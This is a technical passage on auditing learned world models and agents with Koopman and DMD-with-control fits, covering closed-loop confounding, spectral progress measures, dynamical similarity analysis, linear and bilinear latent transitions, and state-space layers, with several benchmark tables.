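Without any action, x grows by 10% per step. Under the policy, the action is always −0.3 times the state, so every recorded step follows x' = 0.8x. When we fit a state coefficient a and an action coefficient b to this recording, every pair with a − 0.3b = 0.8 fits perfectly. The true pair is a = 1.1 and b = 1, but the pseudoinverse returns the pair with the smallest norm, a ≈ 0.73 and b ≈ −0.22.

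Both numbers are badly wrong. With no action for ten steps, the fitted model predicts that x will shrink to 4.5% of its initial size, when it would grow to 2.6 times that size. The action's coefficient also has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that a push upward will lower x. The fitting error is zero throughout, so it does not reveal the problem.

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, describe the general case, in which the action is a function k(x) of the state and regression cannot separate its effect from any terms of the form k(x) in the system itself. A larger dictionary can make this confounding worse because it can express more policies.

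For a linear system with n state coordinates and m action coordinates, the matrix of stacked states and actions must have rank n + m (*Formulas for Data-driven Control*, 2019). In the example, the rank is 1 instead of 2. If the system is controllable, sufficiently varied actions guarantee this rank, but the guarantee requires at least (m + 1)n + m time steps. For 64 latent coordinates and 6 action coordinates, that is 454 steps.

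Varying the actions independently of the state solves this problem. Brunton and colleagues suggest adding white noise to the action or occasionally giving the system a large kick. In the example, two separate steps from x = 1 are enough to find a and b. The policy's own action of −0.3 leads to 0.8, and an action of 0.2 leads to 1.3. Increasing the action by 0.5 therefore increases the next x by 0.5, so b = 1 and a = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

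In a noisy environment, estimating b accurately requires larger added action noise or a longer recording. The standard error of b is roughly the size of the environment's noise, divided by the size of the added action noise and by the square root of the number of steps. If the added noise is a tenth as large as the environment's, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps.

Brunton and colleagues tested the remedy on the chaotic Lorenz system under feedback control, using a method that fits sparse nonlinear equations rather than a matrix. They fitted the equations to 20 time units of data with white noise added to the control signal, then replaced the feedback with a periodic signal. The equations predicted the response to the periodic signal, but equations fitted without an input term did not. *Model-Free Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control for Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes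 a controller that uses the same idea, adding an excitation signal to its own commands while it refits a DMD-type model.

An auditor who already knows B doesn't need to add noise. Proctor and colleagues demonstrate this on a system with an eigenvalue of 1.5, which feedback changes to 0.5. Their method recovered 1.5 from the true B and four pairs of snapshots. Without B, the smallest coefficients that fit the same data perfectly would be 0.25 for the state and −0.25 for the action.

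Feedback also biases the fit when measurements are noisy, because it correlates the system's input with its output. Dahdah and Forbes avoid this by fitting the whole closed loop, with the controller's reference signal as the input, and then using the known controller to solve for the system inside the loop. They tested the method on a simulated Duffing oscillator and a real rotary inverted pendulum. Their derivation assumes a linear controller, so it does not apply directly to a neural policy. They also warn that regularization, which penalizes large matrix entries to steady the fit, can make an unstable system look stable.

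When fitting the operator to a world model's own transition, the auditor can simply choose random actions inside the model. On a physical robot, random actions may be dangerous, so the auditor may have to use small perturbations or a simulator instead. Many learned policies sample their actions at random, which supplies some of the needed variation, but this variation often shrinks as training makes the policy more certain. The auditor can quickly check for this problem by regressing the logged actions on the state coordinates. If the state accounts for nearly all the variation in the actions, the separate estimates of A and B are unreliable.

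### Redman's study of agents in training

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, March 2026) is the most direct test on trained agents. It fitted DMD with control to agents' behavior on three standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it applies torque at the joint between two hanging links to swing the free end above a line. In LunarLander, it fires engines to land a craft between two flags.

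Redman trained agents with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and used 25 independently trained models in each setting. At every checkpoint, each agent ran 100 new trials. Redman then fitted A and B to the recorded states and actions, using delay coordinates for the state.

| | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Training epochs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
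| Epochs between checkpoints | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Longest trial, in steps | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Delays | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank setting | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The rank setting is the share of the data's energy that the truncated fit must retain. Every fit had a mean-squared reconstruction error below 0.01.

Redman tracked the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, which is close to 1 when the longest-lasting mode barely grows or fades. Redman also tracked the rank of the controllability matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], scaled so that full control scores 1. The unscaled rank counts the independent directions in which actions can move the state.

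In CartPole, the PPO agents were performing better than the A2C agents after 200 epochs and had a largest eigenvalue closer to 1. The controllability rank rose with training for both algorithms. The A2C agents' reward hardly changed in 1,000 epochs, but late in that period their largest eigenvalue fell and their controllability rank rose. Redman suspected that they were improving before their reward rose, and trained A2C agents for another 1,000 epochs. Their reward began to climb after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

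Redman concludes that the two numbers may serve as hidden progress measures, which reveal learning before it shows in the score. The extra training came after the measures had moved, so the evidence is better than a pattern found in hindsight, but it is still only one forecast, for one algorithm on the simplest of the three tasks. Redman doesn't count how often the measures move without any later improvement, and the checkpoints are too few to time the changes closely.

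From the first checkpoint in LunarLander, the PPO agents again had a smaller maximum eigenvalue and a higher controllability rank than the A2C agents. The A2C agents improved on both measures early in training and then stalled, and their reward stayed lower.

In Acrobot, by contrast, the A2C agents reached a reward of about −300 within 2,000 epochs while their largest eigenvalue fell rapidly. The PPO agents improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher reward, a larger fall in the eigenvalue and a larger rise in controllability rank. Redman describes the better agents here as less stable, because swinging the links up takes a brief burst of motion rather than a steady state. A control engineer would normally call a smaller eigenvalue more stable, but Redman is contrasting modes that fade with modes that persist. Good performance thus went with more stability in CartPole and LunarLander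 and with less in Acrobot, so an auditor has to know what the task demands to judge whether a change in stability is good.

The measures can also distinguish between agents that perform similarly. After 6,000 epochs on Acrobot, the PPO and A2C agents had similar rewards but very different controllability ranks.

It is less clear what A and B describe in this study. The physics of each task was the same for every agent at every checkpoint, so a fit that recovered the environment's true response to actions would have returned the same A and B each time. The differences must come from the states that each policy visits and perhaps from confounding. An upright pole falls if nobody moves the cart, so a correct A for that position has an eigenvalue above 1. A value near 1 for a skilled agent may partly result from the confounding that turned 1.1 into 0.73 in the example above. The low reconstruction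 error does not rule this out, because the confounded fit in that example had no error.

None of this undermines the measures as summaries of behavior, which is how Redman uses them, but an auditor should not take A for the physics of the uncontrolled cart or B for the effect of a push. The controllability rank may also be somewhat too high because Redman codes left and right as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two entries always sum to 1, so B includes a constant push that the agent cannot switch off.

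All three tasks have a few discrete actions, deterministic physics and fully observed states. Redman leaves harder environments to future work.

### Fits to activations inside a network

Aswani and Jabari (2026), in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, treat the layers of a classifier as time steps. They train an autoencoder to find coordinates in which a linear map carries the network's representation from input to output. A linear map is easy to edit, and they edit it to make the model forget a chosen class in two small tasks, one of which is recognizing handwritten digits. But each layer of a classifier has its own weights, whereas a world model applies the same transition at every step. The linear map is a substitute for the layers, and its eigenvalues have no obvious meaning as rates over time.

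In a language model, one step can be one token. In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a Koopman matrix to the last-layer hidden states of 3- and 7-billion-parameter models working through reasoning problems. Their dictionary was a single layer, which they trained briefly and then froze. They computed the variance of the absolute values of the matrix's eigenvalues. A low variance means that all modes grow or decay at similar rates, which they interpret as rigid computation.

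During ordinary reinforcement learning on image-and-text problems, this variance and the randomness of the models' output both fell sharply within the first 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to favor higher variance on answers that scored above average. With this change, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.5 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 39.2 for the best earlier method with a full set of results. Favoring variance too strongly made performance worse.

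These gains suggest that the spectrum reflects something useful about how the model computes, but they do not show what any single mode represents. The network receives a newly sampled token at every step, but the fit has no input term. It therefore mixes the network's own dynamics with the effect of the text, much as plain DMD mixes a system's dynamics with the effect of actions. Once training optimizes a spectral measure, an auditor can no longer treat that measure as an independent check.

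### Comparing two fitted systems

An auditor may want to know whether two networks work the same way, for instance an agent before and after an update. Comparing their matrices entry by entry is useless, because two networks can encode the same thing in different coordinates. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), from *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023), fits a matrix to each system in delay coordinates and then searches for the rotation or reflection C that best aligns them. The distance is the smallest value of

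‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖,

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks trained to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. The networks had four architectures, but earlier work had shown that they all solve the task with the same arrangement of eight stable states. A standard comparison of the shapes of their activity grouped the networks by architecture. DSA gave nearly all pairs a distance close to zero, and a classifier trained to identify the architectures from these distances did little better than chance. The result depends on a good fit, and *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that the number of delays needs tuning before the linear model captures nonlinear dynamics.

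DSA ignores inputs, so it can report a difference between two identical systems that received different inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) fits A and B for each system, aligns the two controllability matrices, and reports separate distances for the internal dynamics and the effect of inputs.

When a recording omits part of the state, ordinary DMD with control can distort its estimate of B, because an input can act on the omitted part and reach the recorded part a few steps later. Huang and colleagues simulated 20-dimensional systems, recorded only two dimensions, and measured how well each method grouped systems with the same true matrices, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ordinary DMD with control scored 0.19 for B and 0.68 for A. A variant that first estimates the hidden state from past data scored 0.83 for B and 0.94 for A. The same problem should arise when fitting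 a robot's behavior from incomplete sensor logs.

They also trained 15 agents to find the source of an odor in a simulated wind, and compared the five best, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, with five that never succeeded. The best agents' networks responded to inputs similarly to one another and clearly differently from those of the failed agents, but the internal dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly. In October 2026, *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* applied the same distances to reinforcement learning agents containing reservoir networks, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed. In that study, the input combined the current observation with the previous action and reward.

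InputDSA has the same limits as the fits it compares. Huang and colleagues note that it assumes additive inputs, so it may miss an input that multiplies the state. It also works poorly when the input is a linear function of the state, which is another case of closed-loop confounding.

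## Training a world model with linear or bilinear transitions

An auditor who fits a matrix to a finished agent has two models, the network that the agent uses and a matrix that approximates it. A developer can avoid this by making the transition linear from the start and training it together with the encoder. The agent then plans with the same matrix that the auditor reads, so there is no fitting error. But the encoder now has to learn coordinates in which the environment behaves almost linearly, and training can produce coordinates that are easy to predict because they contain very little information.

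### The training losses

Mondal and colleagues use a typical setup. The encoder g turns a recorded state s<sub>t</sub> into a latent state, and the linear transition rolls it forward for τ steps under the recorded actions. Two losses score the predicted latent states ẑ:

consistency loss = Σₖ ‖ẑ<sub>t+k</sub> − g(s<sub>t+k</sub>)‖²

state-prediction loss = Σₖ ‖d(ẑ<sub>t+k</sub>) − s<sub>t+k</sub>‖²

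Here d is a decoder and k runs from 1 to τ. The consistency loss compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of the state that actually occurred. The state-prediction loss makes the comparison in the original variables. If the agent needs rewards, a third loss compares the reward predicted from ẑ with the recorded one. Training adjusts all the networks and the transition together to reduce a weighted sum of these losses.

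*Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015) explains that long rollouts require predicted latent states to match the states the encoder produces, as well as decode correctly. A predicted state may decode to the correct next image even though the encoder would never produce that vector for any image. The next step then starts from a point outside the transition's training data, and the predictions after it are wrong. Auditors also need the two kinds of state to match, because otherwise a probe that reads speed from encoded states won't work on predicted ones.

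### How an encoder collapses

The consistency loss is zero if the encoder outputs zero for every state, because any matrix then predicts the next latent state perfectly. Halving all the latent states also cuts the loss to a quarter without improving any prediction.

Partial collapse is harder to notice. In the two-variable system from the first section, an encoder that outputs only x₁, with a transition that multiplies it by 0.9, has zero consistency loss but no information about x₂. The loss measures only how predictable the coordinates are, so it doesn't penalize the encoder for omitting x₂.

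The state-prediction loss is the most direct protection, since a decoder cannot recover x₂ from a latent state that lacks it. Predicting rewards or costs gives weaker protection. In *DeepKoCo*, van der Heijden, Ferranti and colleagues (2020) trained their model to predict only the task's cost, so that it would ignore irrelevant movement in the camera image. Such a model can leave out anything that does not affect the cost, including things an auditor might ask about, such as a bystander's position. Reward prediction also gives the encoder little to learn from for most of each run if the reward is zero until the task is finished.

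Developers also change how they compute the targets in the consistency loss. They can take the target encodings from a slowly updated copy of the encoder or treat them as constants during training, so that the encoder cannot reduce the loss simply by moving the targets. The collapsed solution still exists, but training is less likely to reach it. When Mondal and colleagues added their model to an agent that learns from pixels, enforcing consistency in both the Koopman coordinates and the agent's own representation promoted collapse, so they dropped the loss in the Koopman coordinates.

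### Balancing simple and expressive representations

In *Information Shapes Koopman Representation*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) treat collapse as one side of a tradeoff. Their training objective rewards mutual information between latent states at different times, a measure of how much one state reveals about the other. This favors lasting modes, whose eigenvalues have absolute values near 1. They also prove a bound on the rollout error that grows with the information lost at each step. But pursuing this objective too strongly concentrates the latent state on a few dominant modes.

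To counter this, they also reward the von Neumann entropy of the latent states. Take the covariance matrix of the latent states and divide it by its trace, so that its eigenvalues p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and exp(S) is the effective dimension. Four directions with equal variance have an effective dimension of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective dimension is about 1.2.

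An experiment on images of a pendulum shows what each term does. The correct latent shape is a cylinder, with the pendulum's angle running around it and the velocity along it. Without the mutual-information term, the latent states were scattered points with no clear shape, and without the consistency term they collapsed. Without the entropy term, the latent states still formed a circle representing the angle, but the velocity direction was suppressed. An auditor could read the pendulum's angle from that last model's latent states, but probably not its velocity.

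Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary Koopman autoencoder on systems without actions. On a simulated flow past an obstacle, some of the autoencoder's eigenvalues collapsed toward zero and its long rollouts drifted. Its normalized error after 50 steps was 0.233, compared with 0.138 for their method and 0.137 for a method designed for chaotic systems. On global weather data, the 50-step errors were 0.118 for the autoencoder and 0.068 for their method.

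A high effective dimension is evidence against collapse, but it doesn't show that the latent state contains any particular quantity. Effective dimension also depends on scale, since multiplying one latent coordinate by ten changes it without adding information.

### How actions enter

The first section showed that a push on x₁ can have opposite effects in different states, which no fixed matrix B can reproduce. The chain rule shows what form the model needs instead. For many robots driven by forces or torques, the rate of change of the state is affine in the action:

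dx/dt = f₀(x) + u₁f₁(x) + … + uₘfₘ(x).

This is a control-affine system. For any observable g, the chain rule gives

dg/dt = ∇g·f₀ + u₁∇g·f₁ + … + uₘ∇g·fₘ.

Every dot product here depends only on the state, so the rate of change of g is affine in the action too. Now stack a finite list of observables, including the constant 1, into a vector z, and approximate each dot product by a weighted sum of the list:

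dz/dt = (A₀ + u₁A₁ + … + uₘAₘ)z + r(x, u).

The first part is bilinear. The remainder r is the projection residual, the part of the true rates of change that no weighted sum of the chosen observables can express. It is zero only if the set of observables is closed under f₀ and under each action term. Brunton and colleagues point out that eigenfunctions of the system without actions are automatically closed under f₀, but closure under each action term is an extra condition.

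According to *Excitation of control-affine systems and Koopman error bounds* (2025), m actions require only m + 1 matrices, so a robot with six motors needs seven.

In continuous time, the push on x₁ fits the bilinear form exactly. If dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, then d(x₁²)/dt = −2x₁² + 2ux₁, with no u² term. The u² term in the first section appeared because that system moves in discrete steps. As *Accelerating the analysis of optical quantum systems using the Koopman operator* (2023) describes, the operator for a finite time step is not affine in the action, so a bilinear model with discrete steps has a first-order error even when the system is exactly bilinear. *SafEDMD* (2024) proves a bound on the error of such a model.

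Mondal and colleagues chose a simpler, additive form,

z' = Kz + Lf(u),

where K and L are matrices and f is the action encoder. In latent coordinates, an action then has the same effect in every state, which is a real restriction. Turning the steering wheel by the same angle moves a fast car sideways and a parked car not at all.

Bruder, Fu and Vasudevan (2020) prove in *Advantages of Bilinear Koopman Realizations for the Modeling and Control of Systems* that every control-affine system has an exact bilinear form, possibly with infinitely many observables, but not necessarily an exact linear one. Adding observables therefore tends to improve a bilinear model, while a linear one may stop improving. On a simulated robot arm, their bilinear model predicted more accurately than the linear one and needed less computation for planning than a nonlinear one.

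A learned encoder can sometimes get around the restriction to additive action effects. For example, if an action multiplies the pressure in a tank, its effect on the logarithm of the pressure is additive, so the encoder can represent the logarithm instead. But the readout from latent state to pressure is then nonlinear, so the auditor can no longer split the predicted pressure into separate contributions in physical units.

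### What an auditor can read from each form

In the table, M(u) is the matrix that the bilinear model uses for action u.

| | Additive, z' = Kz + Lf(u) | Bilinear, z' = M(u)z |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one action | The same for any start state and any other actions | Depends on the start state and the other actions |
| Effects of several actions | Add up exactly | Add up only with extra interaction terms |
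| Start-state error e after k steps | Kᵏe | M(uₖ₋₁)…M(u₀)e |
| Eigenvalues | One fixed list | A separate list for each action |

The one-variable bilinear model z' = (0.9 + 0.5u)z shows how actions at different steps interact. Starting from z = 1, two steps without any action give 0.81. An action of u = 0.2 at either step alone raises the result by 0.09, but the same action at both steps raises it by 0.19. The extra 0.01 comes from the two actions together, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

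Once the actions are fixed, a bilinear model's rollout is linear in the start state, so a start-state error has the same effect wherever the rollout begins. The auditor can also remove one action and multiply the matrices again to find that action's exact effect within that plan. The eigenvalues are less useful because they describe only what happens when the agent repeats the same action. Two matrices that each have only decaying modes can still produce growth when the agent alternates between them.

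### Early models

Embed to Control learned its latent dynamics from images of four simulated tasks, including a pendulum and a three-link arm. Its transition is only locally linear, because a network predicts new matrices A and B and an offset from each latent state. Lusch, Kutz and Brunton's 2018 autoencoder learned Koopman coordinates but did not include actions. DeepKoCo extended it to include them. DeepKoCo's eigenvalues are the same in every state, but the matrix that multiplies a change in the action varies with the state. van der Heijden and colleagues tested DeepKoCo with irrelevant moving systems added to the observations, which increased the pendulum's observation from 3 numbers to 15. Two competing agents learned nothing, while DeepKoCo performed as well as it did without the distractions. To save computation, its planner held the action matrix fixed over a 15-step horizon, which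 caused a tracking error on a robot arm. The section on the accuracy given up for linearity covers two later models, Koopman Dreamer and LEON.

### Mondal and colleagues' benchmark

The additive model of Mondal and colleagues was an early test of linear transitions over long horizons. Because K is diagonal, the prediction after k steps for a coordinate with complex eigenvalue λ and action inputs c is

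ẑ<sub>t+k</sub> = λᵏz<sub>t</sub> + λᵏ⁻¹c<sub>t</sub> + λᵏ⁻²c<sub>t+1</sub> + … + c<sub>t+k−1</sub>.

The same weights 1, λ, λ², … apply to the actions at every step, only shifted in time, so the sum is a convolution. A fast Fourier transform can compute it for all steps at once, whereas a recurrent network has to compute the steps in order.

The diagonal form also controls the gradients that training relies on. Write λ as e<sup>Δt(μ+iω)</sup>, where Δt is a learned time step, μ sets growth or decay and ω sets the frequency. If Lₖ is the loss at step k, then for each latent coordinate

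|∂Lₖ/∂z<sub>t</sub>| = e<sup>kΔtμ</sup> |∂Lₖ/∂ẑ<sub>t+k</sub>|.

Gradients therefore grow exponentially with the horizon if μ is positive, shrink if it is negative and stay the same size if it is zero. Mondal and colleagues fixed μ at −0.2 for every mode and started the frequencies at π, 2π, 3π and so on. Learning μ within narrow limits gave similar results.

Developers partly choose the decay rates in such a model, so an audit can't treat them as evidence about the environment. The start state's contribution always fades, so over a long rollout the model has to produce lasting motion mostly from the action terms, even where the real motion would continue by itself.

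The main test used D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs, with three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) and three mixtures of skilled and unskilled behavior for each. Every model had about 500,000 parameters and predicted 100 steps from a start state and the recorded actions. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted states, averaged over three training runs. The MLP is an ordinary feedforward network used as the transition, the GRU is a recurrent network with gates, and the state-space model combines linear recurrences with nonlinear layers.

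| Dataset | MLP | Transformer | State-space model | GRU | Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.550 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Hopper, full replay | 0.880 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.300 | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 1.320 | 0.310 | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.220 |
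| Walker2d, full replay | 4.500 | 3.300 | 1.200 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 2.860 | 0.840 | 0.520 | 0.280 | 0.300 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.590 | 0.540 | 0.910 | 0.501 | 0.568 |
| HalfCheetah, full replay | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.700 |

The GRU had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets and the Koopman model on the other two, mostly by small margins. Reward errors were also close. The Koopman model trained about twice as fast as the GRU on 100-step sequences (86 updates per second versus 42), but only about a third faster on 10-step sequences.

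The large gap between the Koopman model and the MLP reflects both the form of the transition and the MLP's shorter training horizon, which makes it weaker evidence for linearity. Mondal and colleagues could train the MLP on only 10 steps, because longer sequences often made its gradients explode, and they then tested it on 100. The GRU is a better comparison, and the linear transition nearly matched this nonlinear model at about half the training time.

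Mondal and colleagues also put their model into TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, and tested it on four control tasks. The agent performed better and trained more stably than the original, but the training horizons again differed. The Koopman version used 20 steps and the original used 5, and the original became unstable at 20. Their Koopman model is deterministic, so it doesn't estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

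### K-PWM, a probabilistic bilinear model

*K-PWM* (Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty about the latent state. The model is for robots whose sensors produce numbers rather than images and leave part of the state unmeasured. Its transition is bilinear and its decoder is a small neural network. In place of a separate encoder, it uses an extended Kalman filter to update a Gaussian belief about the latent state, with mean μ and covariance Σ.

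At each step, the filter first predicts. For the chosen action, the transition is z' = Az + b plus Gaussian noise with covariance W, so the belief becomes

μ' = Aμ + b, Σ' = AΣAᵀ + W.

The filter then decodes μ', compares the result with the new sensor reading and shifts the belief in proportion to the difference. The shift is larger when the belief is uncertain and the sensor is precise.

Training cycles through three steps. A smoother estimates the latent states of each recorded run from both earlier and later readings. Closed-form equations then update the transition matrices and noise levels, and gradient descent updates the decoder. The objective is the likelihood of the sensor readings, so latent states that don't reflect the readings score badly. Training still depends heavily on its starting point, which Rajkumar and colleagues obtain by regression on delay coordinates. This regression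 also sets the latent dimension. Training did not converge within its limit of 200 rounds when it started from random matrices or used fewer latent dimensions.

Each model was trained on just 15 runs, with 8 of 17 sensor readings hidden for HalfCheetah, 4 of 11 for Hopper and 3 of 10 for Swimmer. The table shows the root-mean-square prediction error, averaged over ten test runs.

| Model | Hopper, 0.2 s (100 steps) | Swimmer, 6 s (60 steps) | HalfCheetah, 12 s (120 steps) |
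|---|---|---|---|
| K-PWM | 0.0087 | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| MTS3 | 0.014 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 0.045 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| GRU | 0.045 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| HiP-RSSM | 0.049 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Ac-RKN | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

K-PWM's error was 38% to 66% lower than that of MTS3, the best of the other models, and K-PWM trained 7.6 to 15.1 times as fast. Its latent states had only six to nine dimensions, few enough for a person to examine one by one. When Rajkumar and colleagues replaced the bilinear transition with an additive one and kept everything else the same, the error rose substantially. The Hopper result covers only a fifth of a second, with weak torques that keep the robot from falling.

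A second experiment tested control on four simulated robots, whose arms or fingertips had to follow a circle. K-PWM's average tracking error ranged from 0.8 to 6.1 mm, and it was one of the two most accurate models on every robot. It trained in 6.3 to 22.6 minutes on a laptop, 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as MTS3. Embed to Control and one of its successors trained faster than K-PWM. Planning took 5.6 to 22 ms per step, compared with a control period of 20 ms. A model with additive actions planned faster on all four robots and tracked more accurately on one.

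The tracking results are weaker evidence about the world models than the prediction errors are. The planner built its candidate plans around a base sequence that took 85% of its value from the reference commands, so even with a mediocre model it started close to the right answer. The training data also excluded every run in which the robot touched anything.

For a fixed sequence of actions, the prediction step is exact, as Rajkumar and colleagues describe, because the two equations above carry a Gaussian belief through the latent transition without approximation. This exactness does not extend to the nonlinear decoder. If a latent coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and the decoder squares it, decoding the mean gives 0, but the average decoded value is 1. The filter also has to linearize the decoder to use each sensor reading, so the belief from which a rollout starts is already approximate.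 If the readings fit two situations, such as an object on the left or on the right, a single Gaussian may be centered between them, where the object cannot be.

The actions must also be fixed in advance for the prediction to stay Gaussian. An agent that replans will choose later actions based on readings it has not yet received, so those actions are uncertain too. The model multiplies them by an uncertain state, and the product is not Gaussian.

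A belief can be propagated exactly through the model and still be wrong about the real robot. K-PWM treats everything its matrices miss as noise of constant size, but a real robot's errors are probably larger near a collision. The evaluation scores only the mean prediction, so it doesn't test whether the predicted spread is right. The training also doesn't force the transition to be stable.

The planner's objective includes a penalty for large covariance, but this uncertainty penalty doesn't affect which plan it chooses. The planner computes the covariance once, along the base plan, and adds the same penalty to every candidate. Finding the penalty in the logged objective values is therefore not evidence that the robot chose a plan because it was less uncertain.

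## Linear state-space layers and what they leave nonlinear

The models in the previous section make the whole transition linear or bilinear. Several larger world models instead use state-space layers, each of which contains a linear recurrence and passes its output through nonlinear functions. An auditor can read the eigenvalues of each recurrence, but those eigenvalues describe one layer's memory, not the model's prediction.

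The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the Dreamer family as using a "recurrent state-space model", which splits the latent state into a deterministic part and a random part. In DreamerV3, a GRU updates the deterministic part, so that transition is nonlinear throughout, although the name may suggest a linear state-space layer.

### From a differential equation to a layer

A state-space layer starts from a linear differential equation,

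dh/dt = Ah + Bu, y = Ch + Du,

where u is the layer's input, h its hidden state and y its output. To process a sequence, the layer needs a rule for steps of length Δ. If the input stays constant during each step, the exact rule is

h<sub>t</sub> = Āh<sub>t−1</sub> + B̄u<sub>t</sub>, with Ā = e<sup>ΔA</sup> and B̄ = A⁻¹(e<sup>ΔA</sup> − I)B.

For a single coordinate with A = −0.5 per second, B = 1 and Δ = 0.1 seconds, Ā is about 0.951 and B̄ about 0.098. An input's effect on the coordinate decays to 37% of its initial size in 2 seconds, or 20 steps. This is the coordinate's time constant, which equals −1/ln|λ| steps for an eigenvalue λ.

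Albert Gu and colleagues introduced S4, the best-known layer of this kind, in 2021. Training learns the matrices and Δ, but a random starting A performs very poorly because its powers can explode or vanish, as Deng, Park and Ahn (2023) explain in *Facing Off World Model Backbones*. S4 therefore restricts A to a diagonal matrix minus a simple correction, and starts training from a matrix derived to store a signal's history. Later variants drop the correction, so each hidden coordinate has its own eigenvalue. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) describes the linear recurrent unit, a similar design with a diagonal recurrence on complex numbers.

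Mamba (2023) computes Δ, B and C from the input at every step. When Δ is close to zero, Ā is close to 1 and B̄ is close to 0, so the layer keeps its hidden state nearly unchanged and adds almost none of the input. In the example above, Δ = 10 seconds would give Ā ≈ 0.007 and B̄ ≈ 1.99, so the new input would replace nearly all of the hidden state. Mamba-2 is more restricted. It divides each layer into heads, and at each step a head multiplies its whole hidden state by a single number between 0 and 1.

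### Why a stack is not one linear operator

Each layer of a deep S4 model applies a linear recurrence, then a nonlinear function, then another linear map, as *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) sets out. Without the nonlinear functions, the stack would be one large linear system whose eigenvalues are those of its layers. The two-variable system from the first section shows what changes when they are present. With a push u on x₁, it is a stack of two layers with a squaring function between them:

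layer 1: x₁' = 0.9x₁ + u

layer 2: x₂' = 0.5x₂ + 0.31v, where v = x₁².

If the system starts at rest and a single push sets x₁ to 1, then k steps later x₂ = 0.81ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ. The slower-decaying term shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step, which is not an eigenvalue of either layer. The effects of separate pushes also don't add. After three steps, a push of 1 at the first step alone gives x₂ = 0.406, and the same push at the second step alone gives 0.310. Both pushes together give 1.274, and 44% of that is the excess over the sum of the separate effects.

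Squaring is a mild nonlinearity because adding x₁² as a coordinate makes the unforced system linear again. If the function between the layers is instead a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, a positive push reaches the second layer and decays by a factor of 0.9 per step, but a negative push never reaches it.

Rollouts add a loop around the whole stack. In the world model of Deng and colleagues, one network turns the stack's output into a predicted latent state, and another combines that state with the next action to form the next input. Even a single linear layer is then part of a nonlinear recurrence. If the layer follows h' = 0.5h + v and the loop returns v = 0.45h, the combined factor is 0.95, which raises the time constant from 1.4 steps for the layer alone to about 20 for the loop.

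### World models built on state-space layers

Deng and colleagues built the first of these models, S4WM, and compared it with a recurrent model and a transformer. Each model received a recorded tour of a maze and then predicted the images from a second tour using only the actions from that tour. In another task, an agent collected keys and used them up opening doors. The table shows the mean squared image error.

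| Task | Steps watched | Steps predicted | Recurrent | Transformer | S4WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 301 | 200 | 62.2 | 62.9 | 27.3 |
| Four rooms | 501 | 500 | 219.4 | 224.4 | 44.0 |
| Ten rooms | 1,101 | 900 | 323.1 | 360.4 | 224.4 |
| Three keys | 76 | 174 | 5.16 | 1.27 | 0.04 |
| Seven keys | 296 | 654 | 6.28 | 9.24 | 0.10 |

Deng and colleagues limited the transformer's cache to 128 earlier steps to match S4WM's speed and memory use. The transformer still did best when the agent jumped to an earlier point in a short tour and the model had to work out which one. All the environments were deterministic and visually simple.

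Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) put a variant of S4 into DreamerV3 in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*. Their agent, Recall to Imagine (R2I), ran up to nine times as fast as DreamerV3. On Memory Maze, where an agent must repeatedly find colored objects in a 3D maze, R2I beat a human player in the three smaller sizes but not in the largest. On the memory-intensive tasks, policy learning could break down if the policy received the layers' outputs but not their hidden states. An auditor of such an agent should therefore log the hidden states too.

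The newest comparison is less favorable. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents for 100 million steps on each maze size.

| Maze | DreamerV3 (recurrent) | TWISTER (transformer) | R2I (state-space) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 32.7 | 28.2 | 32.5 | 26.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
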